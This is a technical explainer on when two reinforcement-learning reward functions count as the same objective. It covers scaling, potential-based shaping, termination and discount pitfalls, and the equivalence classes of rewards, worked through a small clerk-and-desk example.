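# When two reward functions count as the same objective

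## Rewards, policies and what it could mean to share an objective

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step, receives a number called the reward after each step, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A reward function is the rule that sets those numbers, and for a small problem one can write it out as a table. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, treats the reward as the designer's way of specifying what the agent should achieve, as opposed to how. The chapter also states the reward hypothesis, which holds that all that people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of such a signal. One simple reading of this hypothesis is that a reward function is an objective, and that two agents share an objective when their tables match.

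Similar numbers are a poor guide to whether two rewards share an objective, though. Multiplying every number in a table without zeros by 1,000 changes every entry but leaves the best behaviour the same, because the total for every plan grows by the same factor. For any reward R and a tiny positive number ε, the tables for εR and −εR are almost identical, but the best behaviour under one is the worst under the other, unless R scores all behaviour alike. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use these two cases in *STARC* to reject the most obvious measure of the distance between two rewards, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries.

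### The desk example

The problem is usually set in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, a starting distribution over the states, transition probabilities (the dynamics), a reward function and a discount factor. The next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

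A very small MDP, in which a clerk files papers, is enough for most of what follows. The clerk starts at Desk and can either ask a colleague where a paper belongs or skip the question and file it. Skipping always leads to Filed. Asking leads to Filed half the time and otherwise leaves the clerk at Desk. From Filed, both actions lead back to Desk. The table lists every possible move, with three different rewards for each.

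| From | Action | To | Probability | R_desk | R_ask | R_file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | ask | Filed | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Desk | ask | Desk | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Desk | skip | Filed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Filed | ask or skip | Desk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Asking at every visit to Desk is one policy, and never asking there is another; what the clerk does at Filed makes no difference. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, such as Desk, ask, Desk, ask, Filed, skip, Desk and so on. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with each later step shrunk by a further factor of γ, the *discount factor*:

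G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the desk example, γ = 0.5, so a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a quarter.

Take R_ask, which pays 1 for asking at Desk and nothing for anything else, and suppose the clerk always asks. The return then depends on luck. If every ask leaves the clerk at Desk, the return is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If every ask leads straight to Filed, every other step pays nothing and the return is 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3. The *value function* V averages over this luck: V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. For the policy of always asking,

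V(Desk) = 1 + 0.5 × (½ V(Desk) + ½ V(Filed))

V(Filed) = 0.5 × V(Desk)

Each line is a Bellman equation, which adds the reward now to the discounted value of what comes next. Substituting the second line into the first gives V(Desk) = 1 + 0.375 V(Desk), so V(Desk) = 1/0.625 = 1.6 and V(Filed) = 0.8. Since the clerk starts at Desk, the policy's expected return is also 1.6.

The *action-value function* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s once and following the policy from then on. At Desk, Q is 1.6 for ask. Skipping once gives no reward and moves the clerk to Filed, so Q for skip is 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), the gain or loss from deviating from the policy for one step. At Desk, the advantage is 0 for ask and −1.2 for skip. At Filed, it is 0 for both actions.

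A policy is *optimal* when no action in any state has a positive advantage over it, so every policy that always asks at Desk is optimal under R_ask, whatever it does at Filed. A policy can earn the highest possible return from the start and still act badly in states it never reaches. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a study of how far one can infer a reward from behaviour, that such a policy is not optimal under their definition. This distinction doesn't matter in the desk example, because every policy passes through both states.

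### What a reward can depend on

A reward can depend on the state alone (r(s)), on the state and the action (r(s,a)), or on the next state as well (r(s,a,s′)). The table above has one of each. R_desk gives 1 for every step that begins at Desk, R_ask rewards an action, and R_file rewards a particular move, from Desk to Filed. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) notes that a state reward can assign value only to the states the agent visits. A reward on states and actions can favour an action immediately, whatever follows, and a reward on whole transitions can favour or penalize a particular destination.

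The form r(s,a,s′) is the most general, but it is more general than necessary for any one environment, because we can average the reward over the next state without changing the value of any policy. Averaging R_file gives a reward of ½ for ask at Desk and 1 for skip. But as Skalse and Abate stress, the averaged reward can replace the original only under the transition probabilities used to compute it. If asking led to Filed nine times in ten, the average for ask would be 0.9 instead of ½.

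Batra shows how much the form of the reward matters by varying the dynamics instead of the reward, and looking for cases where the optimal actions stay the same for every reward of a given form. If an MDP contains a real choice, rewards on whole transitions distinguish almost all dynamics in which every transition has positive probability. But near any such dynamics there is a family of others with exactly the same optimal actions for every reward r(s,a) on states and actions, and rewards on states alone reveal even less about the dynamics.

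The choice of form may be a formality for someone who is only writing down a task. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that one can usually move to a narrower form by adding auxiliary states to the MDP. The choice matters when someone infers the reward from data, because the data may contain no information about the auxiliary states. It is also not obvious whether a reward for actions remains the same objective after such a rewrite, and a separate section covers that question.

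### Grouping rewards by what follows from them

An *equivalence relation* is a way of counting things as the same that obeys three rules. Everything is the same as itself. If A is the same as B, then B is the same as A. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Having the same birth year is an equivalence relation among people. Being close in age breaks the third rule, because many small gaps can add up to a large one. An equivalence relation sorts a collection into non-overlapping groups called *equivalence classes*.

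There is an easy way to get such a relation on rewards. Choose any quantity that one can compute from a reward, and count two rewards as the same when the quantity comes out the same. The three rules hold automatically, because they hold for equality. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues build their whole framework on this step, and the quantity can be nearly anything: a number, a policy, a ranking, a probability distribution over trajectories. Each choice cuts the space of all rewards into classes, and different choices cut it differently. The expected returns in the desk example already show this:

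| Reward | Always ask | Never ask | Best action at Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_ask | 1.6 | 0 | ask |
| R_desk | 1.6 | 1.33 | ask |
| R_file | 0.8 | 1.33 | skip |

R_desk belongs with R_ask if we compare rewards by the value of always asking. It belongs with R_file if we compare them by the value of never asking, since a clerk who never asks moves to Filed on every step from Desk and collects both rewards together. R_desk also has the same best action as R_ask, but only because asking tends to keep the clerk at Desk, where R_desk gives a reward, and not because R_desk rewards questions. Whether R_desk is the same objective as R_ask therefore depends on which column of the table matters.

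Some groupings are finer than others. If quantity B can be worked out from quantity A, then any two rewards that agree on A must agree on B. For example, the optimal action values determine the best actions, so rewards with the same optimal Q have the same best actions, but rewards with the same best actions can differ in optimal Q. Where neither quantity determines the other, using both gives a finer grouping than using either alone. Each of the first two columns of figures fails to separate one pair of rewards, but together they separate all three rewards.

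This vocabulary is now routine in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour. For example, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups individual rewards into equivalence classes for one of its proofs, because several rewards can produce the same behaviour in the kind of agent it studies.

This also resolves the puzzle about εR and −εR. Shrinking a reward can change its values a lot without changing which policies are best, while flipping the sign of a small reward barely changes its values but reverses the ranking of policies. With ε = 0.001, the tables for εR_ask and −εR_ask differ by 0.002 in the entry for asking at Desk and agree everywhere else, yet always asking is best under one and never asking is best under the other.

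### The candidates

So "the same objective" needs a stated criterion. The literature offers a good many, and two rewards might count as the same objective when:

- they have the same best policies;
- they put all policies in the same order from best to worst (the policy order);
- they lead an imperfect agent to the same behaviour, given a model of its mistakes;
- they rank single trajectories the same way, or gambles between trajectories;
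- they give every trajectory the same return;
- they give every action the same value in every state;
- they agree in one of these ways under all possible dynamics, and not only under one.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) say the classical answer is that two reward functions share an objective when they agree on the best policies. They think this criterion is too coarse. In their example, an agent must quickly reach a goal square on a small grid that also has a fire square. An agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves the start are both suboptimal, so a criterion that considers only optimal policies doesn't distinguish them, though most people who set such a task would. The policy order also ranks suboptimal policies. Under R_ask, always asking (1.6) ranks above asking half the time (about 0.73), which ranks above never asking (0).

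Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues add that the ranking of policies below the best one matters in practice, because learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy. If two rewards agree only on which policy is best, an agent that learns the second-best policy under one may do very badly under the other.

Others first ask what a goal is, before anyone writes a reward for it. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward function so that a learning agent will take it on. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no reward of the forms above can express. On this view, a reward function expresses a task in numbers, and equivalent reward functions express the same task.

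*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) goes further and defines a goal as a set of preferences over histories, with no mention of an environment. If the preferences obey the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about delay, some reward on single steps represents them, with a discount that may vary from step to step. That reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. This standard is very strict. R_ask gives 0 both to a one-step history in which the clerk skips at Desk and to one in which the clerk skips at Filed, while R_desk gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second. The two rewards therefore express different goals, even though a clerk who always starts at Desk never gets to choose between those histories.

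Bowling and colleagues argue for considering more than behaviour. If a goal is only a ranking of policies, they say, then achieving it takes little more than carrying out the policy that defines it, and intelligence surely involves more than that. The argument is somewhat persuasive as an account of goals, but it is less useful to someone who will use a reward in one known environment, where distinctions that no policy can act on make no practical difference.

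In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) compare rewards by their optimal policies and by how they order policies, because they expect these two criteria to be informative in almost any context. They allow other criteria, and suggest that if a reward will be used to compute something specific, it is natural to treat two rewards as equivalent when they give the same result. A designer who needs only an optimal policy for a fixed environment can then accept a very large class of rewards, while one who plans to use the reward in a new environment needs a smaller class.

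*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer travellers' preferences from their routes and activities, warns that two methods may generate the same policy but interpret the reward differently. One might attribute a choice to preference and the other to random shocks or an unobserved constraint.

Every criterion in the list concerns the task that a reward defines. Abel and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sorg, distinguish this from a second role of reward, which is to provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. Two rewards can define exactly the same task but guide learning very differently.

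## Scaling, constants and potential shaping

The simplest way to rewrite a reward without changing the objective is to change its units, replacing R with aR + c at every step, where a is any positive number and c is any number. This is a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a familiar example. It multiplies the reading by 1.8 and adds 32, so the warmer of two days has the higher reading on both scales.

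The same freedom appears in utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles obey a few axioms of consistency, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that if U represents the preferences, the only other utilities that do are those of the form aU + c with a > 0. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) take this transformation as known and ask what other changes to a reward leave the best policy the same.

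In an MDP the outcome is a whole trajectory, its utility is the return, and a policy is a gamble over trajectories. Scaling therefore leaves the ranking of policies alone, at least while the agent maximizes nothing but the reward. (A penalty on the policy itself, common in language model training, changes that.)

Constants need more care, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern result allows one constant per outcome and a reward function pays out on every step. In an endless discounted task the difference is harmless. Adding c to every reward adds

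c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ)

to every return, whatever the agent does. In the desk example γ is 0.5, so an extra 1 per step is worth 2. Under R_ask, the value of always asking rises from 1.6 to 3.6 and the value of never asking rises from 0 to 2.

### When episodes end at different times

Many tasks end, such as a game or a robot's trip to a door. Each run from start to finish is an *episode*, so a constant added to the reward at every step adds more to a long episode than to a short one.

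Suppose an agent can leave a maze by an exit one step away, for a return of 10, or by a three-step route, for a return of 8, with no discounting. The exit is better. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the exit returns 10 + 2 = 12 and the long route returns 8 + 6 = 14, so the long route is now better. Any constant above 1 reverses the ranking. A negative constant makes short episodes relatively better. For example, a three-step route with a return of 11 beats the exit, but subtracting 1 from the reward for every step reduces its return to 8 and the exit's to 9. Discounting shrinks the effect without removing it, since a constant c adds c + γc + γ²c to the three-step return and only c to the exit's, and the first amount is larger when c and γ are both positive.

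This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern. Different constants, 2 and 6, were added to the returns of the two outcomes, so the new returns are not an affine transformation of the old ones. The same effect explains why a goal fixes the reward only up to scale in the result by Bowling and colleagues. They compare histories of different lengths, so one may rescale the reward but not add a constant to it.

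### Potential shaping

Ng and colleagues found a much larger family of harmless changes. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and call that number the state's potential. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward R with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On every step, potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. In the discounted return, the subtraction on the next step cancels this addition.

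To see what this does to a return, write out the shaping terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each with its proper discount:

- step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) from step 0 cancels against step 1, the γ²Φ(s₂) from step 1 cancels against step 2, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps only two terms remain:

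γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every infinite trajectory by exactly −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the policy order doesn't change. The intermediate potentials cancel within each trajectory, whatever its probability, so the result holds under any dynamics.

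The same argument works from any state onwards. If the agent is in s and takes action a, everything that follows is a trajectory starting at s, so for every policy

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, derives the same formula for the optimal Q from its Bellman equation, without following trajectories. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, whose solution is Q − Φ.

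Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, it cancels from the advantage Q(s,a) − V(s). It also cancels when we compare a policy's value with the best possible value, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum under R also falls 0.1 short under R′. Klassen and the course notes *Reward Shaping* both note this.

Potential shaping can change a reward function in ways that utility theory would not treat as equivalent. If a task can start in two states with different potentials, shaping shifts the returns of trajectories from those states by different amounts, which might change which gamble someone prefers when betting on the starting state. Policies don't affect the starting state, so choosing between them never involves such a bet.

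Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is a special case of potential shaping. If every state has the same potential k, the shaping term is γk − k on every step, which equals c when k = c/(γ−1). Müller and Kudenko (2025) give this formula for k in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With this potential, every return changes by −k, or c/(1−γ), as before.

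### Shaping R_ask

Shaping R_ask with the potential Φ(Desk) = 0 and Φ(Filed) = 2 adds 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 to the reward for moving from Desk to Filed, and 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 to the reward for moving from Filed to Desk.

| From | Action | To | R_ask | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | ask | Filed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Desk | ask | Desk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Desk | skip | Filed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
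| Filed | ask or skip | Desk | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Someone who saw only the last column might guess that the designer wanted papers filed and disliked the walk back. But the values say otherwise. For the policy of always asking, the Bellman equations are

V(Desk) = 1.5 + 0.25 V(Desk) + 0.25 V(Filed)

V(Filed) = −2 + 0.5 V(Desk)

where 1.5 is the average of the two shaped rewards for asking. The solution is V(Desk) = 1.6 and V(Filed) = −1.2. The value of Desk hasn't moved, because its potential is 0, and the value of Filed has dropped by 2 from its old value of 0.8. Skipping once at Desk gives 1 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.4, as it did before shaping. The gap between ask and skip is still 1.2.

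One choice of potential is special. If Φ is the optimal value function itself, here 1.6 at Desk and 0.8 at Filed, the shaped value of every state is zero. Asking then pays −0.2 if it leads to Filed and 0.2 if it leaves the clerk at Desk, which averages to 0, and skipping pays −1.2. These are the advantages from the original problem. All the long-term consequences of an action now show up in its average immediate reward, so a clerk who looked only one step ahead would act optimally. Klassen notes that this would make learning easy, though a designer who already knew the optimal values would have little left to learn. (How shaping affects the speed of learning is a separate matter from whether it preserves the task.)

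Shaping divides rewards into equivalence classes, because shaping with −Φ undoes shaping with Φ, and shaping with two potentials in a row is the same as shaping once with their sum. In the desk example, each class has two free numbers, one for each state's potential.

R_ask and R_desk are not in the same class, even though asking is the best action under both. The shaping term for a move depends on its start and end states, not on the action. Asking and skipping can both take the clerk from Desk to Filed, but R_desk minus R_ask is 0 for asking and 1 for skipping.

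### The bicycle that went round in circles

Designers were adding guidance to rewards long before anyone knew which additions were safe. In an example quoted by Klassen, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

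Klassen's slides illustrate this with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, every other step gives −1, and there is no discounting. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. An agent that goes back and forth then gains 1 per round trip, and over enough trips it can collect more than the 100 at the goal.

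Using potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions fixes this. A step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before anyone added guidance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping methods, corrects the common overstatement that a loop earns no shaping reward. Single steps around a loop can earn plenty of it, and with discounting even the total for a full lap need not be zero. An agent can't gain by looping because the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every policy in the end.

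### The theorem and its converse

Potential shaping preserves optimal policies. *Reward Shaping* credits a similar result to Porteus in 1975, who called it the transformation method. The 1999 paper added the converse, that potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that always preserves optimal policies.

An appendix to *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates the theorem in full. The theorem assumes fixed states, actions, a discount factor and an extra reward F(s,a,s′).

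- *Sufficiency.* If F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some Φ, then for all dynamics and all base rewards R, every policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. (The reverse also holds.)
- *Necessity.* If no such Φ exists, then there are some dynamics and some base reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

In the converse, the designer commits to F first, and an adversary then picks the dynamics and the base reward so that adding F changes which policies are optimal. An F outside the potential form can therefore still be harmless in some tasks.

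A bonus of 0.5 for skipping at Desk isn't a shaping term, because it depends on the action. Adding it to R_ask doesn't change the best policy, because asking is worth 1.2 more than skipping, which exceeds the bonus. If R_ask is first divided by 10, asking is worth only 0.12 more, and the same bonus makes skipping the best action. Never asking is then worth about 0.67 and always asking 0.16. Every optimal policy for the scaled reward asks at Desk without the bonus and skips with it, so adding the bonus leaves no optimal policy in common.

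The proof of necessity generalizes this sort of example. If F isn't a shaping term, it favours one way of behaving over another by some margin, and one can construct a task whose base reward favours the second way by a smaller margin.

Doubling R is always safe, even though it amounts to adding F = R, which is usually not a difference of potentials. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem fixes F before anyone chooses R, while this F changes whenever R does. For the same reason, the course notes *Inverse RL* are mistaken in listing scaling as a special case of the theorem, but they correctly state that more changes may be safe once we fix the dynamics and the base reward. Bahrpeyma makes a similar point against readers who take the converse to mean that all useful guidance must have the potential form.

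In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) extend the theorem to games in which each player has a separate reward and possibly a separate potential. They prove that shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium, a set of policies such that no player can gain by changing policy alone. They also prove that for any other kind of addition to the rewards, there may be a game in which an equilibrium with the addition is not an equilibrium without it.

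### Shaping as a gradient

The original converse is weaker than it looks because its proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. A designer who knows that a robot can't jump across the room can rule out most of those dynamics, and other additions to the reward may be safe under the ones that remain.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that in many cases, partial knowledge of the dynamics doesn't allow any additions to the reward beyond potential shaping. They represent this knowledge as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are possible moves. A move without an edge can't happen, and a move with an edge may have any probability, including zero. Their theorem needs only a graph with *distinguishing actions*, meaning that whenever a state has edges to two different next states, there are two different actions, one for each edge.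 This gives the agent control over where it goes in at least some of the possible dynamics. Potential shaping with a bounded potential is then the only addition that preserves the optimal policies for all base rewards and all dynamics that fit the graph.

The desk example meets the condition. From Desk, the clerk can stay or move to Filed, and the actions ask and skip can be matched to these two moves. Filed has only one next state, so there is nothing to check there. A designer who knew which moves were possible, but not their probabilities or the base reward, could safely add only shaping.

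Some condition is necessary because if ask were the only action at Desk, all policies would behave identically there, and one could add any reward without changing which policies are best. Jenner and colleagues leave open whether their condition is the weakest possible.

Jenner and colleagues treat shaping as calculus. In physics, a potential assigns a number to each point in space, and its gradient is the direction and rate of its steepest increase. Gravity has a potential, so the energy needed to carry a stone from the valley to the summit depends on the two heights and not on the path. Jenner and colleagues define the gradient of Φ along a move from s to s′ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which makes the shaping term a gradient by definition. They define the line integral of a reward along a trajectory as the trajectory's return.

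They call a reward *conservative* if all endless trajectories from the same state have the same return, and prove that this holds exactly when the reward is the gradient of a bounded potential. If a reward is such a gradient, its terms telescope along a trajectory, so the return depends only on the starting state. The converse lets us recognize a shaping term without knowing its potential.

A local test for shaping terms compares the discounted rewards along two routes of two moves each that start in the same state and end in the same state. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of routes a diamond and the difference between their discounted rewards the curl. A shaping term has zero curl on every diamond. If every pair of moves from the same state can be completed to a diamond, as in the desk example, the converse also holds, so a reward with zero curl on every diamond is a shaping term.

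We can use this to check whether R_desk is a shaped version of R_file. Their difference is 1 when the clerk asks and stays at Desk, and 0 on every other move. It passes the earlier check, since it never gives two different numbers to the same move. The clerk can get from Desk back to Desk in two steps by going through Filed or by staying put twice. The discounted total of the difference is 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 through Filed and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 for staying put. These totals differ, so no potential turns R_file into R_desk. The shaping term in the table above passes the test, because its total is 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0 through Filed and also 0 for staying put.

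### The leftover term

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), and everything so far depends on that term going to zero. This can fail in two ways.

Potential shaping can change which behaviour is best if the potential grows without limit. Jenner and colleagues give an example on the integers, and this is a version of it with γ = 0.5. An agent at 0 chooses left or right, then keeps moving one step at a time in that direction forever. Let Φ be zero at 0 and everywhere to the left, and 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on to the right. The shaping term is then 1 for every step to the right: 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1, 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, and so on. An agent that goes right collects a discounted total of 2, while one that goes left collects nothing. The potential roughly doubles with each step right while the discount halves its weight, so the leftover term (the discounted potential of the current state) approaches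 2 instead of 0. This can't happen with finitely many states, because the potential is then bounded.

The other way is much more common, and happens when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. From a state with potential 0, one action ends the episode in g₁ with a reward of 0, and another ends it in g₂ with a reward of 100. The second action is better. Suppose the designer gives g₁ a potential of 1,000 and g₂ a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are then 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so the worse action has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 for g₁ and 109 for g₂.

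In an endless task, the agent would lose the 1,000 on the next step, but here the episode ends first. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, so the agent loses any remaining shaping reward on the last step. Both terminal states then have the same potential, and reaching g₂ earns 100 while reaching the other earns 0.

This rule is easy to confuse with two others. Ng and colleagues required no shaping reward for actions taken in a goal state, but the problem arises on the step into the goal. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero. That fails too, because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state, which can cause the same problem.

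With a single goal and no discounting, a nonzero potential at the goal doesn't change the optimal policy, because every episode's return includes the same extra term, Φ(goal). With discounting, that term becomes γᴺΦ(goal), which can change the optimal policy because it depends on N, the number of steps the agent took to reach the goal.

Grześ's rule also applies when a programmer cuts off training runs after a fixed number of steps, because the last state of each run is then terminal for that run. The state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it. Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential is learned, the programmer has to set it to zero explicitly at the end of each run, because the learning process doesn't guarantee that value.

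The rule explains why the constant of 2 per step caused a problem in the maze and how to fix it. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that the exit and the long route have discounted returns of 10 and 8. A constant of 2 corresponds to a potential of −20 in every state. The potential has to be 0 at the end of the episode, so the last step adds 0 − (−20) = 20 and every earlier step adds 2. The exit, reached in one step, gains 20. The long route takes three steps and gains 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 20 = 20. The returns become 30 and 28, so the exit is still better. In a task that ends, adding a constant per step is therefore safe if the last step adds the discounted sum of the constants the agent would have collected by continuing forever. Müller and Kudenko criticize an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts for leaving this out.

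This repair doesn't work without discounting. A constant potential k then gives a shaping term of k − k = 0, so it can't produce a bonus per step, and the lump sum on the last step would have to be infinite.

### A potential built for another discount factor

The discount factor appears in the shaping term, so shaping that is safe for one discount factor may not be safe for another. Suppose a designer builds the shaping term with γ and an agent maximizes returns discounted by γ′. The total contribution of shaping to an endless trajectory is then

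Σ γ′ᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ′) Σ γ′ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁),

where the sums run over all steps t from 0. The last term is a residue that depends on where the agent goes. It works like an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) for every arrival in a state s′.

Shaping with one discount factor and evaluating with another can reverse the best action in the desk example. R_file gives a reward of 1 for each move from Desk to Filed. Suppose it is shaped with Φ(Desk) = 0 and Φ(Filed) = 3, using γ = 0.5. For a clerk who also discounts by 0.5, never asking is still best, at 1.33 against 0.8 for always asking. For a more patient clerk with γ′ = 0.9, the same shaped reward leaves a residue of (0.5 − 0.9) × 3 = −1.2 for every arrival at Filed, which more than cancels the reward of 1. Never asking is then worth about −1.05 and always asking about −0.69, so asking is better because it makes the clerk reach Filed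 less often. Without shaping, the patient clerk would do best by never asking, at 5.26 against 3.45.

The easiest way to make this mistake is to forget the discount and reward plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is correct shaping for γ = 1, but for an agent with γ = 0.99 it adds 0.01 × Φ(s′) to the correct shaping reward on every step. An agent that stays in a state with a potential of 100 therefore receives an extra 1 per step. If the real reward is small, the agent may prefer to stay near the goal instead of finishing.

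Two rewards that differ by potential shaping are the same objective only under the discount factor used in the shaping term. A designer who changes the discount factor during training has to recompute that term.

### Potentials that depend on time or history

The telescoping argument doesn't require the potential to stay fixed, only that what the agent collects on one step is what it gives back on the next. If the potential at time t is Φₜ, the safe form is

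γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

with the new potential for the state the agent enters and the old one for the state it leaves. Bahrpeyma attributes this version to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). Using the old potential in both places breaks the chain, and leaves a residue every time the potential of a visited state changes. The same thing can happen when an algorithm stores past steps and reuses them later, if it updates only one of the two potentials. Jenner and colleagues obtain the time-dependent form from physics, where one can add the time derivative of any function to a system's Lagrangian (the quantity that determines its motion) without changing how the system moves.

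The potential can also depend on the agent's history so far. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) ask people to name a few subgoals, and the potential rises each time the agent reaches the next one. A potential that depends only on a robot's current position couldn't represent whether the robot has already passed through a doorway. The proof uses the same telescoping sum, with histories in place of states. The history so far is the same whichever action the agent takes next, so its potential shifts the values of all available actions equally. A potential that also depends on the action can shift these values by different amounts, so it requires separate treatment.

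*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applies potential shaping to exploration bonuses, such as a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, which can make an agent settle on a worse policy. The method leaves the bonuses unchanged until the last step of an episode, when it deducts their expected total. In two small grid environments, this prevented the agent from converging to a suboptimal policy. According to Bahrpeyma, however, the guarantee requires that the total bonus not depend on the agent's actions. This condition is hard to meet because exploration bonuses are meant to reward some actions more than others. Later work by the same group replaces the condition with a correction based on the agent's own value estimates.

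## Same best policies, same ranking of policies, same returns

Potential shaping is safe under any dynamics. Someone who knows the transition probabilities can safely make other changes to a reward too, and how many depends on what has to stay the same. The table lists four properties that two rewards might share in a fixed environment, from strictest to loosest. If the agent can reach every state, two rewards that share one property also share every property below it.

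| What the two rewards share | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The return of every trajectory from the start | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| The expected return of every policy | Potential shaping with an average Φ of 0 at the start; S′-redistribution |
| The order of all policies | Any potential shaping; positive scaling; S′-redistribution |
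| The set of optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation |

The list of changes in each row is complete, so if two rewards agree on a row, some combination of the changes listed there turns one into the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved this for the first and last rows, and Skalse and Abate proved it for the two middle rows in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

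### Equal returns

The shaped version of R_ask in the previous section had a potential of 0 at Desk and 2 at Filed. Every trajectory starts at Desk, where the potential is 0, so shaping left every return unchanged. For example, if every ask leads straight to Filed, the rewards are now 2, −2, 2, −2, …, and their discounted sum is still 4/3. Returns also stay the same whatever reward is given to an unreachable transition, which is one that appears in no possible trajectory from the start. The clerk never stays at Desk after skipping there, so a reward of a million for that outcome would not change any return.

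No other changes work. If two rewards have equal returns, their difference has a return of zero on every trajectory from a start state. Any two continuations from a later state can follow the same opening steps, so the difference must have the same return on both. Jenner and colleagues' result on conservative rewards then implies that the difference is a shaping term.

Equal returns are a strict standard, since even doubling R_ask changes the returns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that if only the ranking of gambles between trajectories matters, one may also multiply the reward by a positive number and give all starting states the same nonzero potential.

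Agreeing on the ranking of single trajectories is a much weaker condition than agreeing on the ranking of gambles over them. Suppose a safe action returns 2 and a risky one returns 3 or 0 with equal probability. The safe action is better, since the risky one's expected return is 1.5. Raising the 3 to 5 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes the risky action better, with an expected return of 2.5.

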